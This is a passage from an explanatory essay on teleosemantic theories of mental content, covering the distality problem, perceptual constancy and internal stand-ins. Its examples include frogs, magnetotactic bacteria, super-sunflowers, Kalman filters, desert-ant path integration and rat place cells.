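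Neander offers this as a theory of sensory states, and it is debatable whether a bacterium has any. If we apply the theory anyway, the magnets cannot represent oxygen, since oxygen does not affect them. They can represent the Earth's field, because following the local field was a means of following the Earth's. A bar magnet would then make them misrepresent the Earth's field, but not the location of oxygen.

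The theories therefore disagree about which of these events are errors.

| Theory | A bar magnet leads a bacterium upwards | A frog snaps at a moving pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | No clear error, as the content is indeterminate | No clear error, if the frog cannot learn new cues |
| Millikan | Error, as the water ahead contains oxygen | Error, as the pellet is not food |
| Papineau | Error, if the function is to reach oxygen-free water | Error, as the pellet is not a flying insect |
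| Neander | Error about the Earth's field, but not about oxygen | No error, as the pellet is small, dark and moving |

### Food, or something small and dark

Further experiments on toads would not obviously settle this dispute, because the two sides can agree about what makes toads snap and why snapping evolved. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that disputes about representation are often about more than what an organism responds to and how it behaves. For example, psychologists disagree about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only keep track of their behaviour.

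A common complaint about consumer theories is that they make content too specific. Catching a fly did the frog's ancestors no good if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so the signal might have to represent uninfected food with no crow around. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect. It also requires that small, dark, moving shapes carry information about food, even though the eyes do not detect nutrition itself.

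Oxygen and gravity pose a similar problem, because the frog needed both in order to feed. Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that the signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, which excludes oxygen and gravity because they are normally present whether or not the frog has the signal.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to argue that consumer theories can also make content too remote. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly go to it, and they might not recognise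 a snorf if they saw one. Pietroski thinks it is much more natural to say that the state represents red.

Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food. Papineau thinks that we are imagining more than the story contains. If the kimu used colour vision for several purposes, such as finding apples and avoiding blood, the condition that made all these activities succeed might well be that something was red. If the state only makes them climb away from snorf, saying that it represents safety is less strange. He makes a similar point about real frogs, which have separate visual channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping from threats.

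Neander mainly argues that the contents she proposes fit the science better. Most theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's visible features before less obvious ones, such as whether it is edible. If the toad's signal represents only food, it is hard to use that content to explain how the toad tells a worm-like strip from an upright one. "Small, dark and moving" is much closer to what Ewert's experiments explain.

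It is odd, though, to say that a frog with a mouthful of pellets has made no mistake. Neander can reply that the mistake was not in its vision. Her theory allows visual errors, for example when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch the experimenter's hand or its own legs. But an explanation of why snapping is useful to the frog still has to mention food. Collier considers a theory on which a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, whether or not that thing causes it. The toad's signal then represents both "wormy" and "prey". Collier argues that it can have both contents because they serve different explanatory aims. This seems a sensible way to treat the toad, but a signal that varies with prey also varies with the light from the prey, so such a theory still has to deal with the distality problem.

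Neander's own solution is controversial too. Some critics question whether her second condition is consistent with the basic idea of her theory. Peter Schulte thinks it is, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. An animal that responds to a scent in the air may thereby respond to the fruit that released it, and the second condition then favours the fruit even if we think the animal smells only the scent. Schulte has proposed a modified theory, and he and Garson disagree about whether mechanisms of perceptual constancy can secure distal content. The requirement that content be a cause may also exclude too much. Todd Ganson points out that some visual cues to distance are correlated with an object's distance but not caused by it.

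Other philosophers prefer a content in between. Nicholas Agar suggests "small, dark, moving frog food". Martínez suggests that the signal is about the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, here the fly. Karl Bergman thinks some indeterminacy is acceptable for frogs, as long as it does not spread to human beliefs. Philosophers still disagree, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that the problem has done much to convince people that projects of this kind may be doomed.

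### Things that do not exist

Appealing to biological function might seem to make thoughts about Santa Claus even harder to explain. He does not exist, so selection cannot have favoured a state because it coincided with him.

Some absent things are easier to account for than Santa Claus. A honey bee dances to direct other bees to nectar, and the length and direction of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the food. A dance may represent nectar at a place where there has never been any. On Millikan's theory this is possible because selection favoured the whole system of dances, including the rule that matches each dance to a location. The new dance has a function derived from that system, and it is false if there is no nectar at the location it represents. Papineau extends this to human thought. He doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before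 he wrote it, but the sentence has content because it combines familiar concepts in a familiar way.

Combining concepts explains well how a thought can be about a winged horse, because wings and horses exist. It explains less about a name like "Santa", which isn't a description. Millikan holds that a concept of a thing refers to whatever the concept has the function of recognising, and there is no Santa to recognise. A consumer theorist can still say when actions based on a child's belief about Santa would succeed. If the child leaves out a mince pie for Santa, the plan works only if Santa comes. But this condition uses the name "Santa", so it doesn't explain what the name refers to.

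Dretske and Neander have more difficulty, because they start from relations to real conditions. A state cannot indicate Santa Claus, and a visual system cannot respond to him. Both philosophers would need to build such contents out of simpler ones. Neander does not claim that her theory covers concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not cover even the concept of tomorrow, since no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Her theory would therefore have to be part of a larger one.

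The problem could even arise in perception. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) considers the possibility that objects look coloured to us but have no colour. We would then be wrong in the same way every time we saw a ripe tomato as red. Mendelovici argues that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's have trouble allowing this. If no tomato has ever been red, our ancestors' visual systems cannot have responded to redness, and redness cannot have made their behaviour succeed. These theories would instead make the experience about a property that tomatoes do have, such as how they reflect light, so the experience would usually be correct.

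## Perceptual constancy and the distality problem

Selected functions, like correlations, can involve several links in a causal chain, so a theory of content needs another reason to pick out the distant one. One suggestion is to look at how a perceptual system produces its states, because perception often tracks an object while the light at the eye changes.

### How constancy works

Perceptual constancy occurs when a perceptual state stays the same because some property of an object has stayed the same, even though the stimulation at the senses has changed. A tennis ball doesn't seem to swell as it flies towards you, although its image on the retina gets much larger. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes a similar example from the philosopher Peter Schulte. A toad's prey-detecting neurons respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image on the retina is 2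 or 32 degrees tall. At those angles, the object is about 29 cm away in the first case and less than 2 cm away in the second.

Lightness is hard to track because the light that a surface sends to the eye depends on both how much light falls on the surface and what proportion it reflects. Suppose a white card that reflects all the light falling on it lies next to a grey card that reflects half. Under 6 units of light, the cards send 6 and 3 units to the eye. Under 3 units, they send 3 and 1.5. The white card in dim light therefore sends the same amount as the grey card in bright light, and a visual system that relied only on that amount would respond to both in the same way.

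Balthazar describes an early hypothesis that the visual system avoids this mistake by treating the brightest region as white and judging the others in proportion to it. The white card reflects twice as much light as the grey one in both conditions, so both cards keep their apparent shades. The method fails if the lighting is uneven. If 3 units of light fall on the white card and 9 on the grey one, the white card reflects 3 units and the grey card 4.5, so the grey card looks white. Constancy therefore comes in degrees, and a mechanism that provides it in some conditions can cause illusions in others.

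### Three sensors and a vote

In the earlier thermostat with a single strip, the bend always carried at least as much information about the strip as about the room. With several routes from the room to the internal state, the state can carry more information about the room than about any one sensor. Suppose a thermostat has three sensors in different parts of a room that is warm half the time. Each sensor is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the thermostat's internal state R is the majority vote. R can stay the same while individual sensors change, which gives it a simple kind of constancy.

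R is wrong about the room when at least two sensors are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. R differs from a particular sensor when the other two outvote it, because that sensor alone is right (0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032) or alone is wrong (0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128). The probability of this is 0.16. The formula for binary variables then gives the first two figures below.

| What R carries information about | Mutual information |
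|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.37 bits |
| The room | 0.52 bits |
| Any two sensors together | 0.68 bits |
| All three sensors together | 1 bit |

R carries more information about the room than about any one sensor. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the room affects R through all three sensors rather than through one alone. The inequality does apply to the three sensors together. They determine R completely, so R carries a full bit about them, which is the most a binary state can carry. Even two sensors carry more information about R than the room does. They agree 68% of the time, which settles the vote, and when they disagree, R is equally likely to take either value.

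Four of the eight possible patterns of sensor readings put R in its "warm" state. So R could be about the room being warm or about one of those four patterns occurring. Constancy makes the room a better candidate for what R is about than any single cue, but it doesn't rule out the set of four patterns.

### Cue-pattern contents

Garson reports in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that Dretske discussed constancy in 1981, when his theory relied on information and not yet on functions. Indication requires a probability of one, so constancy seems useful. If a toad's state occurs only when an object is 1 cm high, the state indicates that height but not any particular retinal image, because many different images could have produced the state.

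But whenever the state occurs, one of those images must have occurred, so the state indicates the whole disjunction of them. Imperfect constancy makes the problem worse. When R is "warm", at least two sensors must be "warm", but there is a 10.4% chance that the room is cold. Unless we count sensor errors as failures of channel conditions, R indicates the cue pattern and not the room's temperature.

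Dretske later required that an animal be able to learn new cues. One objection is that the animal's state could still be about the limited list of cues it has learned so far. Garson replies that no mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to that list. The shared mechanism's function is to respond to whatever cues the animal learns, and this function should determine the state's content.

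Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, rejects this alternative, arguing that it faces an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. Such problems could arise because some perceptual systems may be unable to recruit new cues, and because learning that changes what a system responds to may also change what it has the function of responding to. In any case, Dretske's solution does not help with a system whose cues are fixed, such as the three-sensor thermostat.

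In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) presents his own theory as a new version of Neander's. It does not require learning. On this theory, a state represents its most natural normal cause. A normal cause is the kind of cause that produced the state on the past occasions that led selection to favour the system, and the most natural one is the least disjunctive. Toads' ancestors caught prey at many distances, so no single kind of retinal image was present on all those occasions, but a small, elongated object moving lengthwise was. The disjunction of all the images was present too, but it is more disjunctive than the object, so the toad's state represents the object.

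Garson agrees that this gives the right answer but considers it ad hoc, since Schulte adds the condition just to exclude the unwanted contents. Balthazar makes the more serious objection that it may not exclude them. In the example of the two cards, the light from the white card is always the brightest light reaching the eye, however strong the lighting. This is a property of the light, it was present whenever the mechanism worked correctly, and it doesn't seem disjunctive. The same is true of "at least two sensors are warm", which describes four patterns without using the word "or".

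Balthazar disputes the reply that whiteness is more natural because it belongs to the card alone, whereas being the brightest is a relation between regions. Whether a surface absorbs light of a given energy often depends on the gaps between its electrons' energy levels, which are also relations. If whiteness is instead a disposition to reflect light, that disposition can have many different physical bases, so it may be as disjunctive as the alternative. This is a good reason to doubt that naturalness settles the matter for colour, but it is less convincing for size, because being 1 cm high doesn't seem to be a mixture of different physical conditions.

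Neander's theory can exclude cue patterns without calling them unnatural, because the visual system responds to the white card by responding to the brightest region, not the other way round. The same reasoning excludes a disjunction of retinal images or a majority of sensors.

Shea's answer depends on what the system does with the state. In his theory, content comes from the correlations that directly explain how a system achieves an outcome it has the function of producing. Suppose the three-sensor thermostat has the function of keeping the room warm. Running the boiler when R is "cold" achieves this because R usually matches the room. We could instead say that R matches a majority of the sensors, but we would then have to add that the sensors usually match the room. Shea makes a similar point about rats, whose place cells help them find short routes. The cells' correlation with locations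 explains this directly, while their correlation with sensory features explains it only indirectly.

Shea also thinks that arbitrary disjunctions make poor causal explanations. But his approach doesn't depend on this, since "at least two sensors are warm" gives only an indirect explanation even if it isn't disjunctive. His approach therefore answers Balthazar's problem better than an appeal to naturalness does. But on his approach, constancy is no longer what makes the content distal, because a state produced by a single cue could also be about a distant thing if its match with that thing directly explained the system's success.

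### Causes further back

Cue patterns are too close to the system to be what its states are about, but a theory can also imply that they are about something too far away. Garson describes a thought experiment that Schulte uses against Neander. In it, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolve to snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. Responding to red was then a means of responding to potassium, so under Neander's condition the toad's state is about a potassium-rich snack. This conflicts with her view that perception represents visible surface properties, not hidden ones.

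Schulte therefore adds the condition that a state represents the most immediate of its equally natural normal causes. Redness affects the eye more immediately than potassium does, so the state represents something red. The light is an even more immediate cause, so the condition works only if Schulte has already excluded every pattern in the light. If Balthazar is right that a natural enough pattern remains, then under this condition the state would represent that pattern rather than the insect.

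Garson denies that the potassium example is a case of the distality problem. Redness and richness in potassium are both properties of the insect, so we already know that the state is about the insect and are only asking which property it represents the insect as having. He compares this to the dispute about whether a toad represents its prey as a worm, as food or as something small and moving.

This seems right about the insect, but some causes further back are separate things rather than properties of the nearer cause. Examples are the weather that warms a room and the fruit that released a scent.

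Dretske's many routes don't rule out causes beyond the room, such as the weather. The routes all start from the room and pass through different sensors, so they share the room but no single sensor. They also share the weather, which affects all three sensors by way of the room. His original appeal to constancy has the same weakness. If a state indicates the temperature of the room, and that temperature guarantees something about the weather, then by the xerox principle the state also indicates that fact about the weather.

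Shea can exclude the weather, because the boiler keeps the room warm by responding to the room's temperature, however the weather affected it. He is less likely to exclude the potassium. If the toad's snapping functions to supply potassium, the state's correlation with potassium may explain the snapping's success better than a correlation with redness. Shea also doesn't require that a state's content be among its causes. He imagines a frog whose signal responds to patches of light on the ground, where prey usually lands a moment later. On his theory, the signal would represent the prey, even though the prey didn't help cause it.

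Schulte and Shea may disagree about the toad even if they agree about the thermostat. Schulte thinks a theory of perception should say that the toad perceptually represents only what it can see. Shea is trying to explain successful behaviour, and he gives little weight to intuitions about what such simple creatures represent. He accepts that the kimu, imaginary animals that avoid predators by climbing towards red, could have a state that represents the direction without predators.

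### Organisms without constancy

Tyler Burge makes the strongest claim for constancy in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where he argues that a sensory state is a perceptual representation if and only if it is an exercise of a perceptual constancy. On this view, a bacterium that simply follows its internal magnets doesn't perceive anything, while a toad that keeps track of an object's size does. Burge holds that an animal's states begin to be about an objective world, and not just its own stimulation, when it has constancy.

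The constancy criterion mainly answers the representational status question, whether a state represents at all, and doesn't by itself determine which of several things the state represents. A state that tracks the white card also tracks the brightest region of light, at least when the lighting is even, and the criterion doesn't settle which of them it represents. It doesn't rule out causes further back than the card either. If we define constancy as representing the same distal property throughout, we exclude the light but assume the content we wanted to explain. This may not trouble Burge, who isn't trying to define representation in more basic terms, but it limits how much he can help those who are.

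Some critics, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, deny that constancy is enough for perceptual representation. The three-sensor thermostat gives this doubt some support, because its state can stay the same while the sensors vary, but few people would say it perceives the room. Burge could reply that majority voting is not genuine perceptual constancy. He would then need to say what more is required, without simply adding that the state must be a perception.

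Burge also objects that teleosemantics applies too widely, to states that no one should call perceptions. In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) tries to answer this objection by combining some of Burge's insights with a theory on which a state's content depends on the system that produces it. His 2018 theory is similarly restricted, because if constancy is what secures distal content, a sensory state without constancy has no determinate distal content. Dretske reached a similar conclusion about his magnetic bacteria.

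Neander's condition doesn't require more than one route. A creature with a single light-sensitive patch could respond to light as a means of responding to a shadow overhead, and so represent the thing that casts the shadow. This avoids making distal content depend on sophisticated processing, but it strengthens Burge's complaint.

Shea takes an intermediate position, requiring the system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The requirement resembles perceptual constancy, but it applies to what a system achieves rather than what it perceives. Shea also accepts that simple systems may have less determinate contents than complex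 ones. A frog's signal may not distinguish between a flying insect and a flying nutritious object, and he sees no reason why it should.

Balthazar describes an animal that inherited constancy from ancestors that never needed it. Their visual systems could have coped with changing light, but the lighting was always the same. Each colour therefore always produced the same pattern of light at the eye, and that pattern caused the ancestors' states as regularly as the colour did. Balthazar considers this a minor problem that Schulte could probably fix by modifying his theory. As the theory stands, though, if two animals had identical visual systems, constancy would secure distal content only for the one whose ancestors saw things in varying light.

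## Internal stand-ins for things out of contact

Constancy mechanisms need sensory stimulation. A toad can keep track of a beetle's size at different distances only while light from the beetle reaches its eyes. If the beetle goes behind a stone and the toad waits for it on the other side, the toad must be relying on something inside itself. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that representation begins with gaps in contact like this one.

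### The middle distance

Smith's first example, in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), is an imaginary species of "super-sunflower" that lives among the redwoods of California. According to popular belief, ordinary sunflowers turn to follow the sun. An ordinary one would stop when the sun went behind a tree, but the super-sunflower keeps turning in the shade, at about a quarter of a degree per minute. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* explains that this leaves the flower more nearly facing the sun when the sun reappears.

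If a redwood hides the sun for 80 minutes, the sun moves 20 degrees in that time. An ordinary sunflower stays still and ends up 20 degrees out. A super-sunflower that keeps turning, slightly too slowly, at 0.24 degrees per minute, covers 19.2 degrees and ends up only 0.8 degrees out. It can do this without any signal from the sun because the sun moves regularly and because the same 80 minutes pass for the flower and the sun. Downes (2009), in *Notes on Brian Cantwell Smith, Rehabilitating Representation*, quotes Smith on this shared passage of time, which also explains how a clock can keep time with events that have no effect on it.

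While the sun is behind the tree, the flower's position still carries information about where the sun is. But by the data-processing inequality, it cannot carry more than it did when contact ended, and any irregularity in how the flower turns will reduce the amount.

Smith calls this "non-effective tracking", using "effective" for whatever can act as a cause. He places it in a "middle distance" between a world of interlocking gears, where everything moves together and nothing can lose contact, and a world of drifting particles that never interact, where there is no contact to lose. Things in our world are loosely connected, so a flower and the sun can affect each other at some times and not at others.

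A simple error check shows why it is useful for a stand-in to stay the same when the thing it represents changes. A computer stores a string of 32 binary digits, 19 of which are ones, together with a short code for the number 19. If a cosmic ray flips one digit, the string has 18 or 20 ones, and the mismatch with the code reveals the damage. (Two flips in opposite directions would go unnoticed.) The code has to match the string when the computer stores them, but it must not change with the string after that, because it would then always match and never reveal an error.

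The same slack makes error possible. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, reports Smith's view that once contact breaks, nothing guarantees that the mechanism will keep matching the distant thing. The flower also has to do all the adjusting, because nothing it does affects how the sun moves. If someone turns the flower's pot through 90 degrees while the sun is behind the tree, the flower keeps turning at its usual rate but now points at the wrong part of the sky. The error doesn't affect its movement until the sun comes out.

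### Reference is not a force

The sun has no effect on the flower during those 80 minutes, yet its position determines whether the flower is pointing the right way. Smith (2002), in *God, Approximately*, explains this by saying that reference is not a causal process at all. He notes that people can refer to the Pharaohs, to a future president, and even to events so distant that no signal travelling at the speed of light could connect them with the speaker. Someone can also refer to the temperature of the sun's surface immediately, even though light takes eight minutes to travel between the sun and the Earth.

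Referring to something cannot be a way of affecting it, because that would break the laws of physics. According to Downes's notes, Smith compares reference to the relation between the numeral "2" and the number two. The numeral designates the number, but designating is not an event and takes no time or energy. Similarly, a woman becomes an aunt the moment her sister gives birth, even if she is on another continent and hears about it a week later.

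This leaves the problem of how a relation with no causal effect could matter to what a system does. Smith's answer is that the system uses its internal states in place of the connection it lacks, and acts on them. A physical system can respond only to what reaches it here and now. But because the world has slack in it, the system can rearrange its own states with little effort, without moving the things they are about. What those states refer to sets the standard for whether the system has acted appropriately.

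Downes objects that the word "appropriately" assumes a goal that the definition doesn't explain. He also thinks that one thing represents another only if some third party interprets it that way. We could describe a coiled spring as representing whatever coiled it, but a spring cannot misrepresent anything. Selected functions offer a reply to both points. Super-sunflowers would turn in the shade because turning had brought their ancestors more light, so the turning could fail in its function whether or not anyone was watching. A spring has no such history unless somebody designed it for a purpose. Smith's account therefore needs a theory of functions, to which it adds an explanation of why a system would benefit from having states that nothing outside it currently controls.

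Toribio mainly criticizes Smith's larger attempt to explain how the world comes to contain subjects and objects. To avoid assuming that distinction, Smith speaks of an "s-region" that tracks an "o-region". Toribio argues that these terms play much the same part as "subject" and "object", and that Smith has therefore assumed what he set out to explain. This seems a fair criticism of the metaphysics, but the flower is still a good example for anyone willing to assume that flowers and suns are separate things.

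The super-sunflower makes up for its separation from the sun but does not take advantage of that separation, and Smith didn't claim that it has genuine thoughts about the sun. A commenter on Drossbucket's post suggests what taking advantage might involve. Someone who sees fish in a stream can go away and, while the fish are out of view, get bait and a net and ask a friend to get the frying pan ready, then come back to catch the fish.

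### Emulators

A stand-in is an internal state that a system updates to represent something it has lost contact with. The updating distinguishes it from a record, such as a photograph of the sun at noon, which accurately shows where the sun was then but not where it is at three o'clock.

*Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), by Andy Clark and Rick Grush, describes a possible internal stand-in for a moving arm. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the arm return to the brain too late to guide the movement. The brain could get round the delay with an emulator, a circuit that receives a copy of the commands sent to the muscles and predicts the feedback. The brain can then use the prediction to correct the movement before the real feedback arrives. Clark and Grush regard this as a minimal case of internal representation because the circuit takes the place of the arm. Although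 the arm is present, its current position has not yet affected the brain, so the brain is out of contact with it for a fraction of a second.

Grush developed the idea in *The Emulation Theory of Representation* (2004). He proposed that the brain can run an emulator while holding back the movement, which would explain how people imagine moving. He also distinguished emulators that predict sensory signals from those that predict the state of the body or the surroundings. The distinction matters for the distality problem because a circuit that only predicts the next signal from the arm might represent the signal rather than the arm.

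Grush's model of how prediction and feedback combine is the Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to estimate things they can't measure exactly. It keeps two numbers, an estimate and the variance of its error, which is the average of the squared error. Suppose a control room is estimating the position of a train in a tunnel. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds the distance it expects the train to have travelled to the estimate, and adds *q* to the variance *v*, because the train's speed is not perfectly predictable.
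2. If a measurement with error variance *r* arrives, it moves the estimate towards the measurement by a fraction *w* = *v*/(*v* + *r*) of the difference. The variance then falls to (1 − *w*)*v*.

If the variance of the position estimate is 1 square metre when the train enters the tunnel and each step adds 1, the variance after eight steps without a signal is 1 + 8 = 9, so a typical error is about 3 metres. If the train is expected to travel 5 metres per step, the estimate is now 40 metres into the tunnel. A sensor with an error variance of 1 then measures the train's position as 43 metres. The weight on the measurement is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the new estimate is 40 + 0.9 × (43 − 40) = 42.7 metres, and the new variance is (1 − 0.9) × 9 = 0.9.

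The weight of 0.9 is the best one available. The new error consists of (1 − *w*) times the old error plus *w* times the sensor's error. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the result is (1 − *w*)² × 9 + *w*² × 1, which is smallest when *w* is 0.9. The weight rises with the time out of contact:

| Steps without a signal | Variance before measuring | Weight on the measurement | Variance after measuring |
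|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Even after eight steps, the stand-in is worth having, since the sensor alone would leave a variance of 1. But this depends on knowing how unreliable the stand-in is. If the filter were wrongly set to add only 0.1 per step, it would calculate a variance of 1.8 for the stand-in and give the measurement a weight of only 0.64. The combined estimate would then have a true variance of 1.56, which is worse than using the sensor alone. The filter cannot detect this mistake during the gap, because it calculates the variance from the settings it was given. It also cannot detect a breakdown in the tunnel, so the estimate would keep moving after the train had stopped.

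Updating also helps show what the estimate is about. The last signal before the gap came from a train at the tunnel's entrance. Each update makes the estimate a less accurate record of that signal but keeps it roughly right about where the train is now. So the updating makes sense only if the estimate is about the train's present position, or about something that changes with it, such as what a sensor beside the train would read. A theory like Shea's helps decide between these, because the estimate's purpose is to prevent collisions, and trains collide because of where they are.

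A stand-in contains much less than the thing it replaces. No one can tell from the control room's two numbers whether the train is on fire. Smith argues that, except in trivial cases, local stand-ins can never capture everything that matters about distant things. One reason is the amount of computation required. He estimates that a game of chess has around 10¹²⁰ possibilities, so no physical system could go through them all, even though chess is finite. Real stand-ins therefore have to rely on short cuts.

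### An ant's way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for dead insects on the salt pans of North Africa. They wander until they find one, then head directly for a nest whose entrance may be just a tiny hole in the ground. They do this by path integration, using their own movements to keep an updated record of their direction and distance from where they started. Biologists call this record the home vector. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, the ants get their direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and their distance from their strides and the visual flow their movement produces.

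If an ant walks 10 metres north and then 5 metres east, the nest is √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 metres away, 26.6 degrees west of due south. The nest stays still, but the ant must update this vector at every step because its position changes.

Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner tested how desert ants keep track of the way home in *Path Integration in Desert Ants, Cataglyphis fortis* (1988). They made ants walk out along channels with a sharp turn, released them on open ground and recorded which way they headed. The ants made small, systematic errors that depended on the angle of the turn, which suggested that they were using an approximation. By trigonometry, a short step at an angle δ to the direction directly away from the nest adds cos δ times its length to the distance home. Müller and Wehner's model uses 1 − δ/90 instead, with δ in degrees. Both give 1 for a step directly away from the nest, 0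 for a step sideways and −1 for a step back towards it, but at 60 degrees the exact figure is 0.5 and the approximation gives 0.33. On a natural route with roughly as many left turns as right turns, these errors in direction largely cancel out.

Brains may have a simple way of adding vectors. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of the wiring of part of the fruit fly's brain, describes how a wave of activity across a group of neurons could represent a vector. The wave's height gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the direction. Adding two such waves produces another wave of the same kind, which represents the sum of the two vectors. For the ant's two-part walk, 10 cos θ + 5 cos(θ − 90°) equals 11.2 cos(θ − 26.6°). The study presents this as a suitable mechanism for path integration, though fruit flies may or may not use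 path integration the way ants do.

The clearest evidence that ants count their strides comes from Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf, in *The Ant Odometer* (2006). They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from the nest to food. At the food, they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig-bristle stilts and shortened others' legs to stumps. They then put the ants in a parallel channel and measured how far each walked before it began searching for the nest. Ants with normal legs walked about 10 metres, those on stilts about 15, and those on stumps less than 6. When the altered ants later walked both ways on their new legs, they searched at about the right distance.

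These results fit a vector that is accurate at the food and becomes inaccurate on the way back. If stilts make each stride 50% longer, an ant that has walked 10 metres has taken only as many strides as would normally cover 6.7 metres. Its vector still has 3.3 metres left, so the ant keeps walking. The nest did not influence where any of these ants stopped, because the channel they were in did not lead to it.

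Two considerations favour saying that the ant's vector is about distance to the nest, and that ants on stilts are wrong about that distance. If the vector were about the number of strides left, these ants would make no mistake, because they took the number of strides they should have. First, *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that ants' path integration remains accurate when part of the journey crosses a series of hills, which lengthens the walk without moving the food any further from the nest in a straight line. A bare count of strides would give the wrong distance, so the ants must be correcting for the slope, which gives the vector something like constancy. Stilts defeat the correction because nothing in the ants' history prepared them for a sudden change in leg length. Second, getting home depends on how far away the nest is, not on how many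 strides an ant has taken.

Like the variance in the Kalman filter, the error in path integration grows during a trip. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* notes that longer foraging trips produce larger errors, so an ant that relied on path integration alone might miss the nest entrance and die of heat. Ants therefore use landmarks where there are any, and search systematically if they arrive and don't find the nest. They can also follow the plume of carbon dioxide from a nest, but other colonies' nests give off carbon dioxide too. A homing ant ignores these plumes until its vector has nearly run out, which keeps it from entering the wrong nest.

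Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, found that having a vector is not enough to stop an ant from following plumes. Vectors from foraging had this effect, but the new vector that an ant builds up during an unsuccessful search, which points back to where the nest should be, did not. Heat stress alone could not explain the difference. The difference would make sense if a failed search is evidence that path integration has gone wrong, since smell then deserves more weight. The ants need not calculate variances to behave this way, because two fixed modes, one for homing and one for searching, would produce the same result.

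The usual model of a single running vector may also be too simple for some species. *Route retracing* (2024) attributes several vector memories to ants that follow trails. Some insects may use a food vector, which leads them back to a place where they have found food. *Wood ants learn the magnetic direction of a route but express uncertainty* gives two criteria for telling whether an ant is using one. The ant must face the food for a sustained period, at least 230 milliseconds in that study, and must do so from well off the direct line between the start and the food. On that line, an ant could face the food just by keeping to a remembered compass direction.

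### Sequences towards a remembered place

A home vector tracks an ant's present position, but an emulator could also represent places the animal has yet to reach. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster looked for something like this in *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals* (2013). They recorded from up to about 250 neurons at a time in the rat hippocampus, the part of the brain that contains place cells. The rats searched an arena 2 metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. Each day, one well was "home". The rats alternated between finding food at an unpredictable well and returning to the home well for more.

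Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence, in the order they would fire if the rat ran along a particular path. Before trips home, these paths tended to lead from the rat's current position to the home well. They matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even when it had never made that journey before, so the sequences were not simply replays of old trips.

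It is less certain that such sequences are plans. Anna Gillespie and colleagues, in *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice* (2021), used a maze with several arms in which the rewarded arm changed from time to time. The sequences did not predict which arm a rat would choose next. They more often represented places where it had found food earlier and places it had not visited recently, which suggests they help preserve memories. The two tasks were different, and the hippocampus may well both plan and preserve memories.

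In *Left–Right-Alternating Theta Sweeps in Entorhinal–Hippocampal Maps of Space* (2025), Abraham Vollan and colleagues studied a different kind of sequence, which occurs several times a second as a rat moves about. These sequences sweep outwards from the rat's position, alternately to its left and right, and extend into places it has never visited and cannot reach. So a sequence that runs towards a place isn't enough to show that the place is the rat's goal. Pfeiffer and Foster's evidence is stronger because the sequences they recorded favoured the home well, which changed from day to day. Still, all three studies suggest that the hippocampus can produce states that correspond to places where the rat is not.

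### Doing without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world, and he advised using the world as its own model instead. He built robots from layers of simple control circuits that each connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, and another made it wander. Such a robot does not have to store a wall's position, because it can sense the wall whenever it matters.

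An ant following a plume of carbon dioxide seems to need no record of the plume, because it can smell it. But Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994) that examples of this sort avoid the difficult cases, which they called "representation-hungry" problems. Some involve things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, which a system cannot sense when it needs to. Others involve properties such as being valuable, which have no common physical appearance, so a system cannot recognize them just by responding to the light or sound from each object.

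The first group is very mixed. A nest 100 metres away and Santa Claus are both absent, but an ant starts forming its stand-in for the nest, the home vector, while it is at the nest. Nobody can be in contact with Santa Claus, so even if thinking about him requires internal states, they cannot get their content the way the home vector does.

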